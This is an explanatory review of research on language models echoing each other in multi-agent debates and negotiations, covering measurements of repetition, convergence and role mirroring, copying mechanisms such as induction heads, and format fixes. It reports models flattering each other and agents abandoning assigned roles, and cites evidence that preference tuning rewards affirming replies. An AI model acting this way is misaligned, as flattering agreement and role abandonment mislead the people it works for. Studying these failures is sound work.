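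When two copies of GPT-4.1 nano discussed phones in schools, their late messages became near-identical paraphrases of a general statement about responsible citizenship. Copies of Nemotron debating violent video games repeated slogans word for word. Ko and Geiping chose these transcripts to illustrate each model's habits, so the examples don't show how often such repetition happens.

### Agreement, thanks and talk about the conversation

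Models in a debate have to keep replying even after they run out of arguments. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score how far each message agreed with the one before it, from −1 for outright rejection to 1 for full endorsement. GPT-OSS-20B also divided the content of each message among eight types. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Model | Agreement with the previous message | Social or linking content with no argument | Comments about the conversation itself |
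|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.12 to 0.53 | 2.4% to 27.0% | 6.5% to 47.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 to 0.85 | 1.5% to 50.6% | 1.2% to 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 to 0.80 | 2.5% to 43.0% | 1.6% to 4.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 to 0.90 | 1.6% to 31.4% | 3.5% to 12.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 to 0.84 | 1.3% to 22.8% | 2.1% to 14.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 to 0.36 | 3.3% to 10.8% | 2.2% to 7.3% |

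By the last three turns, about half of what GPT-4o mini wrote contained no argument. About three-quarters of what Claude Haiku wrote was social content or comments about the conversation. In a debate on school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash-Lite, for example, Gemini thanks its partner for a thoughtful point, GPT-4o mini returns the compliment, and soon each is calling the other's commitment inspiring.

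Such messages add little, but simple thanks are not an echo, and the judge's labels don't distinguish the two. The labels include rebuttal, concession and elaboration but not restatement, so the judge had to label any paraphrased echo as something else, most likely elaboration. The share of elaboration rose from about 16 percent at the start of the debates to 35 percent at the end. Some of that increase may be real development of an argument and some may be echoing.

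Some of Claude Haiku's comments about the conversation are about repetition. In a debate with Gemini Flash-Lite on banning mobile phones, Haiku pointed out that they had reached a strong consensus and asked whether they had tested it or were now just reinforcing it. Gemini replied with a paraphrase echo of this diagnosis. It called the observation astute and agreed that they had moved into joint problem-solving and might be reinforcing a consensus without fully testing it.

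Haiku later described the cycle, in which Gemini would state a position, Haiku would complicate it, Gemini would absorb the complication, and the discussion would become more abstract. Gemini agreed with this as well. Haiku's comment had given Gemini something new to repeat, though one conversation isn't enough to tell how often naming the habit fails to stop it.

Other models picked up Claude Haiku's tendency to comment on the conversation. When they debated it, such comments took up about 15 percentage points more of their messages, on average, than when they debated copies of themselves. Flattery spread too, most strongly from Gemini Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini. A model can pick up these habits without restating any particular message, much as people in a meeting start thanking each other once someone has begun.

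Conversations between copies of the same model can lose most of their content. According to Ko and Geiping's summary of the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, using fewer and fewer different words. Their own self-play runs with Claude Opus 4.5, which they limited to ten turns to save money, also became symbolic, with messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." These conversations had clearly stopped making progress, but their last messages may not have been echoes, because there was so little content left to restate.

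### How far partners converge

A debate may end in similar messages because the partners influenced each other, or because both models always end debates that way. To separate these, Ko and Geiping first looked at where each model ends up when it debates a copy of itself. They took the embedding of its final message on each topic and measured how far apart two models' final messages were. Then they had the two models debate each other and measured the distance again. Contraction is the proportion by which the distance shrank:

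contraction = 1 − (distance after debating each other / distance after debating copies of themselves)

If two models' final messages are normally 1 unit apart but are 0.75 apart after the models debate, the contraction is 25 percent. A negative value means the messages were further apart than usual.

Across 17 pairs of models, the difference between partners shrank by a mean of 23.6 percent, so partners usually become somewhat more alike, but most of the difference remains. The largest reduction was 68.0 percent, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The lowest value was −1.3 percent, for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, with a statistical uncertainty range of about −12 to 9 percent, so those two models may not have moved closer or further apart at all.

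Like the blind replies used to calculate excess similarity, this comparison allows for what each model would have written about the topic with a different partner. But it measures convergence, not restating. It uses only the final messages, so a debate full of echoes could score low if the two models said goodbye differently. Two models could also score high by both ending on a polite summary, without copying each other. And if copies of a model echo each other constantly, that repetition goes into the baseline and doesn't appear in the result.

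Models can also converge without agreeing. After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked the models how strongly they supported the proposal. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers, and GPT models that had started as opponents sometimes became more supportive. Grok kept to a strong position even though the embeddings of its messages as supporter and as opponent moved close together.

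Partners often influenced each other unequally. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own usual ending towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement in that direction and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27. Four of its five partners moved towards it more than it moved towards them, and the difference with the fifth, Qwen 3.5, was too small to be sure of. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.67, but it was paired with only one other model, GPT-4o mini, so this figure may reflect GPT-4o mini as much as GPT-4.1 nano. It is therefore risky to assume that a model measured with one partner will behave the same way with another.

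### Slipping into the partner's role

Role mirroring is the least like echoing of these behaviours, but it has some of the most detailed figures. Shekkizhar and colleagues had one agent, a customer, negotiate with another that was selling a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, goals and tools, such as a search of the hotel's available rooms, and the other agent saw only its messages. The agents stopped when they reached a deal or had taken about twelve turns each. In the study, 22 versions of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta played the customer and three played the seller, across 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations.

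GPT-4o then read each completed conversation and judged whether an agent had abandoned its role and, if so, which agent and in which message it first happened. In one hotel booking, the customer agent began talking like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

Echoing rates varied with the model and the type of sale. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations across the three types of sale, while GPT-5 stayed between 2 and 10 percent. GPT-4o varied much more, with rates of 58 percent in car sales, 25 percent in hotel bookings and 17 percent in supply deals. Size did not explain the differences, since the two Llama 3.1 models had rates of about 9 and 12 percent, lower than those of many larger models.

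These percentages are the share of completed negotiations in which the judge found at least one failure. A negotiation counts even if the agent stayed in its role for most of its messages, so the share of messages affected would be lower.

The failure tended to come late, first appearing at turn 7.6 on average. Conversations that contained it averaged 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the others. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the agents' attention to their instructions may weaken as the conversation grows. But by the seventh or eighth turn of a ten-turn negotiation, the two sides are probably also settling terms, which is when a customer has the most reason to talk about packages and prices. A longer negotiation that reached this stage later would help separate the two explanations. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely lost their roles, but when they did, it was earlier, around the third or fourth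 turn.

To check the judge, the researchers reviewed 150 conversations themselves, half of which it had marked as failures, and agreed with it in 91.1 percent of cases. That agreement is good, but it leaves more doubt about the low failure rates than the high ones. Suppose the judge is wrong about 9 percent of the conversations it marks as failures and 9 percent of those it passes. A measured rate of 70 percent would then correspond to a true rate of about 66 percent, but a measured rate of 5 percent would correspond to about 13 percent, because the judge would have missed failures among the many conversations it passed. The errors may not divide so evenly, but the large gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 is safer to rely on than GPT-5's exact figure.

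Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested consultations between a doctor and a patient, which involve no bargaining. Role mirroring was rarer there, and most of the models showed none. They propose that the doctor's authority keeps the two roles apart, but note that role mirroring is harder to tell from ordinary cooperation when two agents share information. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Its rate was 30 percent in the consultations and 11.5 percent in the sales, so a low rate in one kind of conversation doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

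## Why a model copies what it has just read

A language model is more likely to produce text that resembles what is already in its context. Models learn this in training because it usually improves their predictions. An article that mentions a town or a technical term once will probably mention it again, so earlier words help predict the next one. In a discussion, the most recent words are usually the other speaker's.

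Researchers have traced part of this tendency to particular components inside models. But they mostly studied isolated facts and sentences, so applying their results to a debate about the school week takes some inference.

### Completing a familiar sequence

Current language models use attention heads to retrieve information from earlier in their context. At each position, a head gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others and passes information from them to the current position. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model used in several of these studies, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. Heads in later layers can use what earlier layers have computed.

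Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* how two heads in different layers can work together to copy a sequence. Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the model has to choose the next token.

1. The first head has already given each token information about the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it follows "cat".
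2. The second head, called an induction head, starts from the current token, "cat", and searches the context for a token that follows an earlier "cat". It finds "sat".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "sat".

If the model then writes "sat", the same search leads it to "on", and it can continue this way to the end of the sentence. The search also works on random strings of tokens, so the heads are not just recalling common phrases from training.

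Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads form quite suddenly, early on, just as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. For small models made only of attention layers, the researchers had strong causal evidence that induction heads are responsible for most of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two appeared together.

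Induction heads explain well how a verbatim echo continues once it has begun. In the school-week example, speaker A says that working parents "need childcare on the fifth day". When speaker B writes "working", an induction head would raise the probability of "parents". B then departs from A's wording with "needing", but "childcare" matches again, and the heads would then raise the probability of "on the fifth day". Induction heads explain less well why B brought up working parents at all, because an induction head needs a matching token before it can complete anything.

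Some induction heads also match text more loosely. In a model with 40 layers, one head connected words with their translations in another language. Another matched short lines by their pattern instead of their exact words. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", also a month and an animal, and less to "grey bird", which shares the word "bird". In tests on similar problems, it directed about 65 percent of its attention to the correct places.

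A paraphrase echo could arise in much the same way, with the model following the order of its partner's points and replacing each phrase with an equivalent. Olsson and colleagues describe literal copying as a special case of translation, from English into English. But they illustrated loose matching with only a few selected heads and could not work out how those heads operate, and they did not test whether such heads make a model restate what somebody has said.

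### Words that become likelier by appearing once

A word that appeared earlier in the prompt can become more likely even when no earlier sequence matches the current text. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete statements such as "Greece is located on the continent of". When they put "Japan is in Asia" in front, the probability of "Asia" rose. When they instead put in a single random word, such as "Promotion", its probability rose too, although it made no sense as an answer. They call this effect contextual entrainment.

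The effect appeared in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The distracting words normally had probabilities between about 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added context could multiply these by 10 to 100. False statements boosted their words more than true ones did, so meaning also affected the size of the increase. Irrelevant facts and random words slightly lowered the score of the correct word in all but one of the models, but a related fact could help even if it didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.1 8B initially completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but favoured "Spanish" after reading that people in Russia speak Russian.

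Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They gave each head in Llama 3.1 8B an on-off switch and trained the settings to widen the gap between the correct word and the distracting one while switching off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this procedure selected 36 of the 1,024 heads. The table gives the average rank of the distracting word among all possible next tokens, where 1 is the most likely.

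| | Without the distracting context | With the distracting context |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 1,756.7 | 37.5 |
| 36 heads off | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

Turning off those attention heads removed most of the context's effect. The model could still answer other kinds of factual question, and its scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most 3 percent.

However, the correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions. The context made the wrong city far more likely, but still less likely than the right one. Entrainment may have more influence in a discussion, where there is rarely a single correct next word. If a reply about the four-day week could reasonably open with money, teachers or school lunches, a modest boost to the subjects already mentioned might determine which one the model chooses.

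The heads also differed between kinds of question, ranging from 30 heads for questions about a country's language to 110 for questions about a product's maker. One small set of heads is therefore unlikely to control all copying in a conversation.

### From single words to whole sentences

An echo consists of sentences, so Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, provide a closer test. They put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, then calculated how likely the model was to give that same sentence as its answer. They compared this with its likelihood when the model saw only the question:

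sentence entrainment = mean log-probability per token with the sentence in the context − mean log-probability per token without it

A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, and averaging it over tokens lets us compare sentences of different lengths. Across base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the average entrainment was 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. These increases multiply, so a ten-token sentence would become nearly 600 million times as likely. It could still be improbable, because the chance that a model produces a particular ten-token sentence unprompted is often far smaller than one in 600 million.

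These changes also affected what the models wrote. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4 percent of questions correctly without added context, but 44.7 percent after reading a true statement about something else. When the added statement gave a false answer to the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", accuracy fell to 22.4 percent. The instruction-tuned version lost less accuracy, scoring 79.2, 73.0 and 55.3 percent in the same three conditions. A wrong answer isn't always a copied one, so these figures don't measure how often the models repeated the statement.

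Instruction tuning left the underlying tendency almost unchanged. Sentence entrainment was 2.11 in the base version of Llama and 2.14 in the tuned version, 2.42 and 2.32 in Gemma, and 1.67 and 1.48 in Mistral. Tuning therefore seems to have made the models better at answering correctly despite the added sentence, but it seems to have done little to make that sentence less likely. This matters for echoing because a discussion often has no correct answer for the model to give instead of repeating its partner's words.

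Liu and Chu also searched for heads that affect copying across different kinds of question. They found a separate set for each of 16 kinds, then kept the heads that appeared in at least half of the sets. Switching off these shared heads, 2 to 4 percent of the total, reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01, while switching off the full set for each kind of question reduced it to 0.05. Some heads therefore affect copying across many kinds of question, but much of the copying depends on heads that vary with the kind of question.

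Without added context, losing the shared heads lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with models in a debate and measure the new-content share of their messages. Verbatim echoes might become rarer, but the models might also replace them with paraphrases or become worse at referring to what their partners had said.

### Copying in larger models

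Whether larger models copy less depends on what they copy. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, the largest with over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. They measured how much a word's appearance in the context raised its logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability.

| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Increase in the smallest model (111 million parameters) | Increase in the largest model (13 billion) |
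|---|---|---|
| A false answer ("The capital of Germany is Munich") | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A true, related statement ("The Eiffel Tower is in Paris") | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| A random word ("Calculator") | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The larger models boosted words from meaningful statements less than smaller models did, and words unrelated to the question more. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, another family of models. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that making a model larger strengthens both its ability to reproduce patterns from the context and its ability to filter out information that conflicts with what it has learned. Random words give it nothing to filter out, so larger models copy them more.

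A partner's message in a discussion is mostly relevant and often plausible, so the related statements are the closest comparison. With those statements, the boost fell by almost half but remained larger than the boost for a random word. An opinion about school hours also differs from a claim about Germany's capital, because the model may have no stored fact that conflicts with the opinion. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia are older and much smaller than the models people now use for discussions.

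Liu and Chu's results may help to explain paraphrase echoes. They used statements of opinion based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. In the Qwen3 models, entrainment by an exact statement fell from 3.91 to 3.35 as the models grew from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. But a statement also made another sentence on its topic more likely, and this effect grew with size in every family they tested, from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. They conclude that smaller models depend more on the particular tokens in the context and larger ones more on a representation of its topic or style.

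If that is right, larger models may paraphrase their partner more and copy the exact wording less. However, the other sentence in this test expressed the opposite opinion on the same survey question. If the context opposed having immigrants as neighbours, for example, the researchers measured the probability of a statement that welcomed them, which would be a rebuttal in a discussion. The result shows that a message makes its topic more likely to come up again, but not that the model will repeat the message's claim.

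A better test would compare the increase for a paraphrase with the increase for a sentence on the same topic that makes a different point. If the paraphrase gained more, the model would be favouring the claim as well as the topic. Repeating this comparison across model sizes would show whether paraphrase echoing grows as verbatim echoing shrinks.

### How repetition strengthens itself

One repetition makes another more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this with a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it texts like "I love oranges. I love" and compared the probability of "oranges" with its probability after "I love" alone. They tested 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of random words, repeating each up to 100 times.

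More than 90 percent of a sentence's tokens were more likely the second time it appeared. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. When the researchers had the model write freely and always choose the most likely token, it kept repeating one sentence about a lunar crater. They suggest that choosing tokens partly at random can prevent this, since it sometimes leads the text away from the sentence before the repetition builds up.

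The same process could operate between speakers. When B echoes A, the context for A's next turn contains two versions of the claim, and if A repeats it again, B's context will contain three. This would fit the chatrooms in which messages became more alike over time. The effect could be stronger in self-play. Xu and colleagues found that repetition grew fastest for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability, and a message written by a copy of the model will often contain such sentences.

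Their experiments, though, used continuous text without speakers or labels, and exact repetitions instead of paraphrases. The model was also small and had no training in conversation. Molnar and colleagues offer some evidence from dialogue, using models they had trained further on transcripts of people talking. In telephone conversations, the number of times a phrase had already recurred helped to predict whether the models would repeat it. People were more likely to repeat longer phrases, but the models' repetition did not depend on length. These results support the idea that repetition in the context encourages more of it, although the phrases were short and the models were from the GPT-2 generation.

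### Why repeated rewording settles into a cycle

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can avoid getting stuck by putting everything in new words. They had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each time, the model saw only the latest version.

The texts soon began to alternate between two forms. In one example, GPT-4o mini reworded a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. In the seventh round, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority. In the eighth, it "acts as a protection" against "overpowering", and in the ninth it was a safeguard against dominating again. To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one from two rounds earlier:

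two-step similarity = 1 − average edit distance between each version and the version two rounds before

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. For English sentences, the scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to above 0.8 for GPT-4o and several others. A text that never changed would also score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove there is a cycle. But when Wang and colleagues compared every round with every other, the even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did the odd-numbered ones, and the two groups clearly differed.

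Suppose a model prefers to reword "safeguard" as "protection" and "protection" as "safeguard". If it is repeatedly told to paraphrase, it will alternate between the two, even with no memory of earlier versions. The researchers found that, as the rounds went on, each new version became easier to predict from the previous one, and the previous version became just as easy to predict from the new one. Similar cycles appeared when models repeatedly polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal, or translated it back and forth.

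Neither changing the instruction from round to round nor alternating between GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B broke the cycle. The second result is the most relevant to discussions because it suggests that different models share many of their preferred wordings. Two models that start paraphrasing each other might therefore keep exchanging the same two versions of a claim, with each message looking new beside the one before it. Comparing each message only with the previous one would understate the repetition, which would show up in a comparison with the message two turns earlier.

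Part of the convergence may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the texts. In each round they generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, whereas a program running a discussion normally generates a single reply. They report that the pattern persisted when they made word choice more random, although the versions then differed more.

The bigger limitation is that the models were told to paraphrase, whereas models in a discussion are told to contribute. The experiment can help to explain why models that have begun to restate each other don't reach new ideas by rewording, but it can't explain why they start. Similarly, the copying mechanisms account reasonably well for B's sentence about childcare, which keeps most of A's words, but they do much less to explain why B opens with "You're right" and then explains A's first point in different language. That looks more like a habit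 in how B treats whoever it is answering.

### What preference tuning might add

Echoing could come from preference tuning, in which developers train a model towards the answers that human or machine raters prefer. If raters like replies that agree with them and repeat their points, the model should learn to write more of those replies.

Bian and colleagues looked for signs of this in two collections of rated answers that researchers commonly use for such training. People rated the answers in PRISM from 0 to 100, and AI rated those in UltraFeedback from 0 to 10. The team counted an answer as preferred if it scored above the middle of the scale and as dispreferred if it scored below. They then measured how similar each answer was to its prompt.

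| Collection | Preferred answers | Dispreferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 97,108 | 39,634 |
| UltraFeedback | 387,224 | 124,504 |

In both collections, the preferred answers were more similar to their prompts on average (p < 0.001), and the gap was larger in PRISM. The preferred answers were also more positive in tone. Bian and colleagues infer that training on such data may encourage replies that repeat the meaning of earlier text, and that this may contribute to the repetition in their simulated chatrooms.

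They chart the similarity gap but don't give its size as a number. As with the chatrooms, the p-value is no substitute, because with samples this large even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

Similarity to the prompt is also a weak sign of redundancy. A good answer to a question about repairing a bicycle tyre will mention bicycles, tyres and repairs, while an evasive or irrelevant one may not. Raters would then prefer the more similar answer because it was useful. Dispreferred answers made up only 29 percent of PRISM and 24 percent of UltraFeedback, so the comparison is largely between acceptable answers and the worst ones, where relevance probably matters most. Splitting each collection at the midpoint also mixes answers to different prompts. Comparing two answers to the same prompt, and counting the claims in each that merely repeat the user, would be more informative.

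Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, but still conclude that human raters tend to favour answers that affirm over answers that challenge. This goes beyond what they measured, which was similarity and positive tone, neither of which is the same as agreement. They cite earlier studies in which models repeated users' beliefs even when those beliefs were wrong. Those studies make it more plausible that training rewards agreement, but that would not by itself explain echoing, since a model can agree in one word without restating anything.

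Their own chatrooms provide some evidence that preference tuning is not the main cause. They describe the older version of GPT-3.5 as trained to follow instructions but with only limited alignment to human values, yet it was not among the three models with the lowest similarity. One of those three was an ordinary chat model from DeepSeek, so training in reasoning can't fully explain the three models' lower scores either. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. But the base models Liu and Chu studied were strongly inclined to repeat sentences before any instruction tuning, which suggests that tuning at most adds to an existing tendency.

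Clark and Schaefer treat a paraphrase as evidence that the listener has understood. Raters may therefore reward an answer for accurately restating their request, even when the restatement doesn't flatter them and a direct answer would have shown the same understanding. Researchers could test this by giving raters two replies that differ only in whether they first restate the prompt. To find out whether such a preference causes echoing, they would then need to tune two copies of one base model, only one of them with a reward for restatement, and compare the excess similarity of each copy's replies in a discussion.

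## How the format of a discussion increases or reduces echoing

The program running a discussion controls what text each model receives, whose name goes on each message, who has to speak, what a message must contain and when the discussion ends. Designers can change all of this without retraining the models. But researchers who have tried this mostly measured role mirroring or the accuracy of final answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about echoing.

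### Who seems to be speaking

When two models, A and B, talk in a chat format, each should receive its own messages labelled as the assistant's and its partner's labelled as the user's. A program can't do this if it sends both models the same transcript with fixed labels. If it labels A as the user and B as the assistant, the labels are right for B, but A receives B's messages under the label that normally marks its own. A may then continue as though it had written them.

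Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, describe a way to avoid this. SPASM is a system for generating conversations between a client who wants help and a responder. It stores each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. Before an agent's turn, the program makes a copy of the history with labels that suit that agent:

- "self" for messages that this agent wrote;
- "partner" for messages that the other agent wrote.

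The wording and order of the messages stay the same. In a larger group, the program could give each partner a separate label or give them all the same one, but Luo and Laban tested only pairs.

Luo and Laban ran conversations with a shared transcript and with relabelled histories, keeping the models, characters and instructions the same. Two trained annotators and a judge model, Qwen-Max, then checked conversations for role mirroring, which Luo and Laban call echoing. They marked a conversation as a failure if any message suited the partner's role better than the speaker's own. The table gives the percentage of conversations with a failure.

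| Client | Responder | Shared transcript, annotators | Shared transcript, judge | Relabelled, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 82 | 76 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63 | 64 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen-Plus | 57 | 52 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 32 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus | 24 | 20 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | GPT-4o mini | 9 | 8 | 3 |
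| Qwen-Plus | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 22 | 12.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | Qwen-Plus | 19 | 16 | 7.2 |

The annotators found no failures in the relabelled conversations for any pair, but the judge still flagged between 3 and 24 percent of them. These flags may have been wrong. Luo and Laban compared the judge with the annotators on shared-transcript conversations and found that 97 percent of its flags were correct. Their figures fit a sample of 50 conversations in which the annotators marked 43 as failures and the judge wrongly flagged one of the other seven. Seven conversations are too few to show how often the judge flags a conversation that contains no failure.

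The zero is not certain either, because Luo and Laban write in one place that the annotators read every relabelled conversation and in another that they read only those the judge had flagged. If they read only the flagged ones, they would have missed any failure that the judge missed. Still, even the judge's figures fell in eight of the nine pairs, so relabelling very probably reduced role mirroring, though it may not have eliminated it.

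Luo and Laban also asked the client agents about their values, motivation and ways of coping with stress, before and during the conversation. With relabelled histories, the later answers generally stayed closer to the original ones. The improvement was largest for GPT-4o mini's answers about stress, while DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable change.

Role mirroring and echoing occur together in one of their shared-transcript conversations. The client is overwhelmed by financial planning, but in its second message it asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" and adds that a budget would show where the money goes and make the process less daunting. The responder agrees that a budget can help and that seeing everything laid out makes planning easier. The client has lost its role. The responder has stayed in role but produced a paraphrase echo, which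 the annotators had no reason to count.

Correct labels don't always prevent role mirroring. In the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, each agent had its own history, and the code for one of their experiments finds an agent's past messages by looking for the assistant label. The agents therefore seem to have had correctly labelled histories, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in most of its negotiations. Luo and Laban suggest two other causes that could explain this. The first is that training teaches models to give help rather than ask for it, so a model playing a customer may slip back into serving one. The second is that once one agent slips, its message becomes an example for the other.

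Relabelling may reduce echoing less than it reduces role mirroring, because the partner's words remain in the context and induction heads can still match them under any label. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same history with each set of labels and comparing the excess similarity of its replies.

### What each speaker has read

A speaker who writes before reading anyone else's message cannot echo it. Such drafts can also serve as blind replies to compare with what the same models write after reading each other.

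In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) provide a rough comparison of the two arrangements. They ran groups of three agents for three rounds, using two versions of Qwen2.5 32B, one tuned to follow instructions and the other for code. In some groups, the agents answered in turn and could see all earlier answers. In others, each agent wrote a first answer alone, then read everyone's answers and revised its own.

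On mathematics problems, the code version scored 33 percent when uniform agents answered in sequence and 77 percent when they wrote their first answers alone. The instruction version scored 35 and 63 percent. But assigning roles to the agents in the sequence raised the sequential scores to 59 and 60 percent, so reading order was not the only factor. The groups also chose their final answers in different ways. A fairer test would change only whether agents see each other's first answers, and would measure both how much new content they produce and their accuracy.

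Having agents write alone first doesn't determine what happens once they read each other's answers. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), pairs of small models judged whether behaviour in a story fitted a country's social norms. Each model decided alone, exchanged feedback with its partner and then decided again. In 19 of 21 pairs, both models were more accurate after the exchange than a single model answering once.

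Some of that improvement may have come from having a second try, since a model's accuracy also rose when it reviewed its own answer without a partner. Both partners did better after debating than after reviewing their own work in only nine of the 21 pairs. In those nine pairs, the feedback may have contained new arguments, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

The cost of repetition to a group can be put in numbers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, treat each agent's answer as a noisy estimate of the truth. If all N answers are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their average is as informative as this many independent answers:

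effective number of answers = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If four agents' answers have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the group has the equivalent of 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, independent answers. At a correlation of 1, it has the equivalent of one, however many agents join. Echoing raises the correlation, but this calculation is only approximate because real answers won't all be equally reliable or equally alike.

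Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried passing on only messages that disagree. Four agents first answer a question independently. Another model reads their answers, along with the majority's answer, and picks the ones that differ most from each other and from the majority. The program passes these on word for word, and the agents answer again. In one arithmetic problem, two agents answered 117 and a third gave the correct answer, 124. The group kept the wrong answer in an ordinary debate but changed to 124 when it received only the selected messages.

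The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, which included arithmetic, formal logic and medical questions.

| Model | Vote on independent answers | Debate with all messages | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

For two of the four models, reading everybody's messages gave worse results than voting on the independent answers, even though the researchers reported the better of the two rounds for each debate. For all four models, reading only selected messages gave better results than reading all of them.

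It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from disagreement. When the filter kept the most similar answers instead, Qwen2.5 3B still scored 73.0 percent on arithmetic, compared with 46.3 percent in a full debate and 79.7 percent with the usual filter. Scores varied between runs by about five or six points, so the gap between the two filters could be partly chance. Agents may have benefited mainly from reading fewer messages, or from the confidence scores and majority answer that the method adds to their prompts. However, agents still read most of the messages in the two tasks where Nguyen and colleagues counted, since the filter kept an average of 2.7 to 3.8 out of four.

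They also report that the method increased diversity, but they measured this on the messages that the filter kept. The filter chose those messages for their differences, so greater diversity was close to guaranteed. We would need to know what the agents wrote after reading the messages to tell whether selection reduces echoing, because an agent that reads a single dissenting message could still paraphrase it.

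### Whether everyone has to speak

An agent can easily fill a turn by restating the last message. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' hotel bookings, GPT-5 played the hotel and confirmed a king room at $140 with Wi-Fi, breakfast and late checkout. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the customer, replied that "Mr. Smith" was all set, repeated the room, price and extras, and said it looked forward to welcoming him. This reply both echoed the hotel's message and mirrored its role, and it came when the agents had nothing left to arrange. Both had a tool for ending the conversation, so the customer didn't need to reply.

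Giving a model the option to stay silent may therefore not be enough to prevent echoing, as the chatroom results of Bian and colleagues also suggested. A model has to recognise that its message would be redundant before it can choose not to write it.

A short statement that nothing has changed would be the next best thing. Chun and Ahmed found such statements in at most 0.35 percent of messages when agents were revising answers they had first written alone, and in 2 to 16 percent of messages in debates. They infer that agents rarely discuss whether to stop and so keep refining their answers unnecessarily. But they didn't report how often an answer was unchanged, so we can't tell how many full messages a short statement could have replaced.

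Ki and colleagues let each agent choose, on its turn, whether to comment on its partner's answer or reflect on its own. Of the six pairs that included Llama 3, two had higher final accuracy with this choice, one of them by only 0.1 points, and four had lower. An agent that chose reflection still had to write something, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if agents could skip a turn.

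The program could instead make the decision by letting the model write its message, measuring the new-content share, and leaving the message out of the transcript if the share is too low. The model would still have to generate the echo, but the repeated claim would stay out of the next speaker's input, which matters because each repetition makes another more likely. The risk is that a strict program would also discard useful repetition, such as a repeated payment amount that the other agent needs to confirm.

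### What a message has to contain

Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced role mirroring by making agents split each reply into two fields, one for a short description of the agent's role and one for the message. The program passed only the message to the partner. Across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models, the average rate of role mirroring was about 9 percent.

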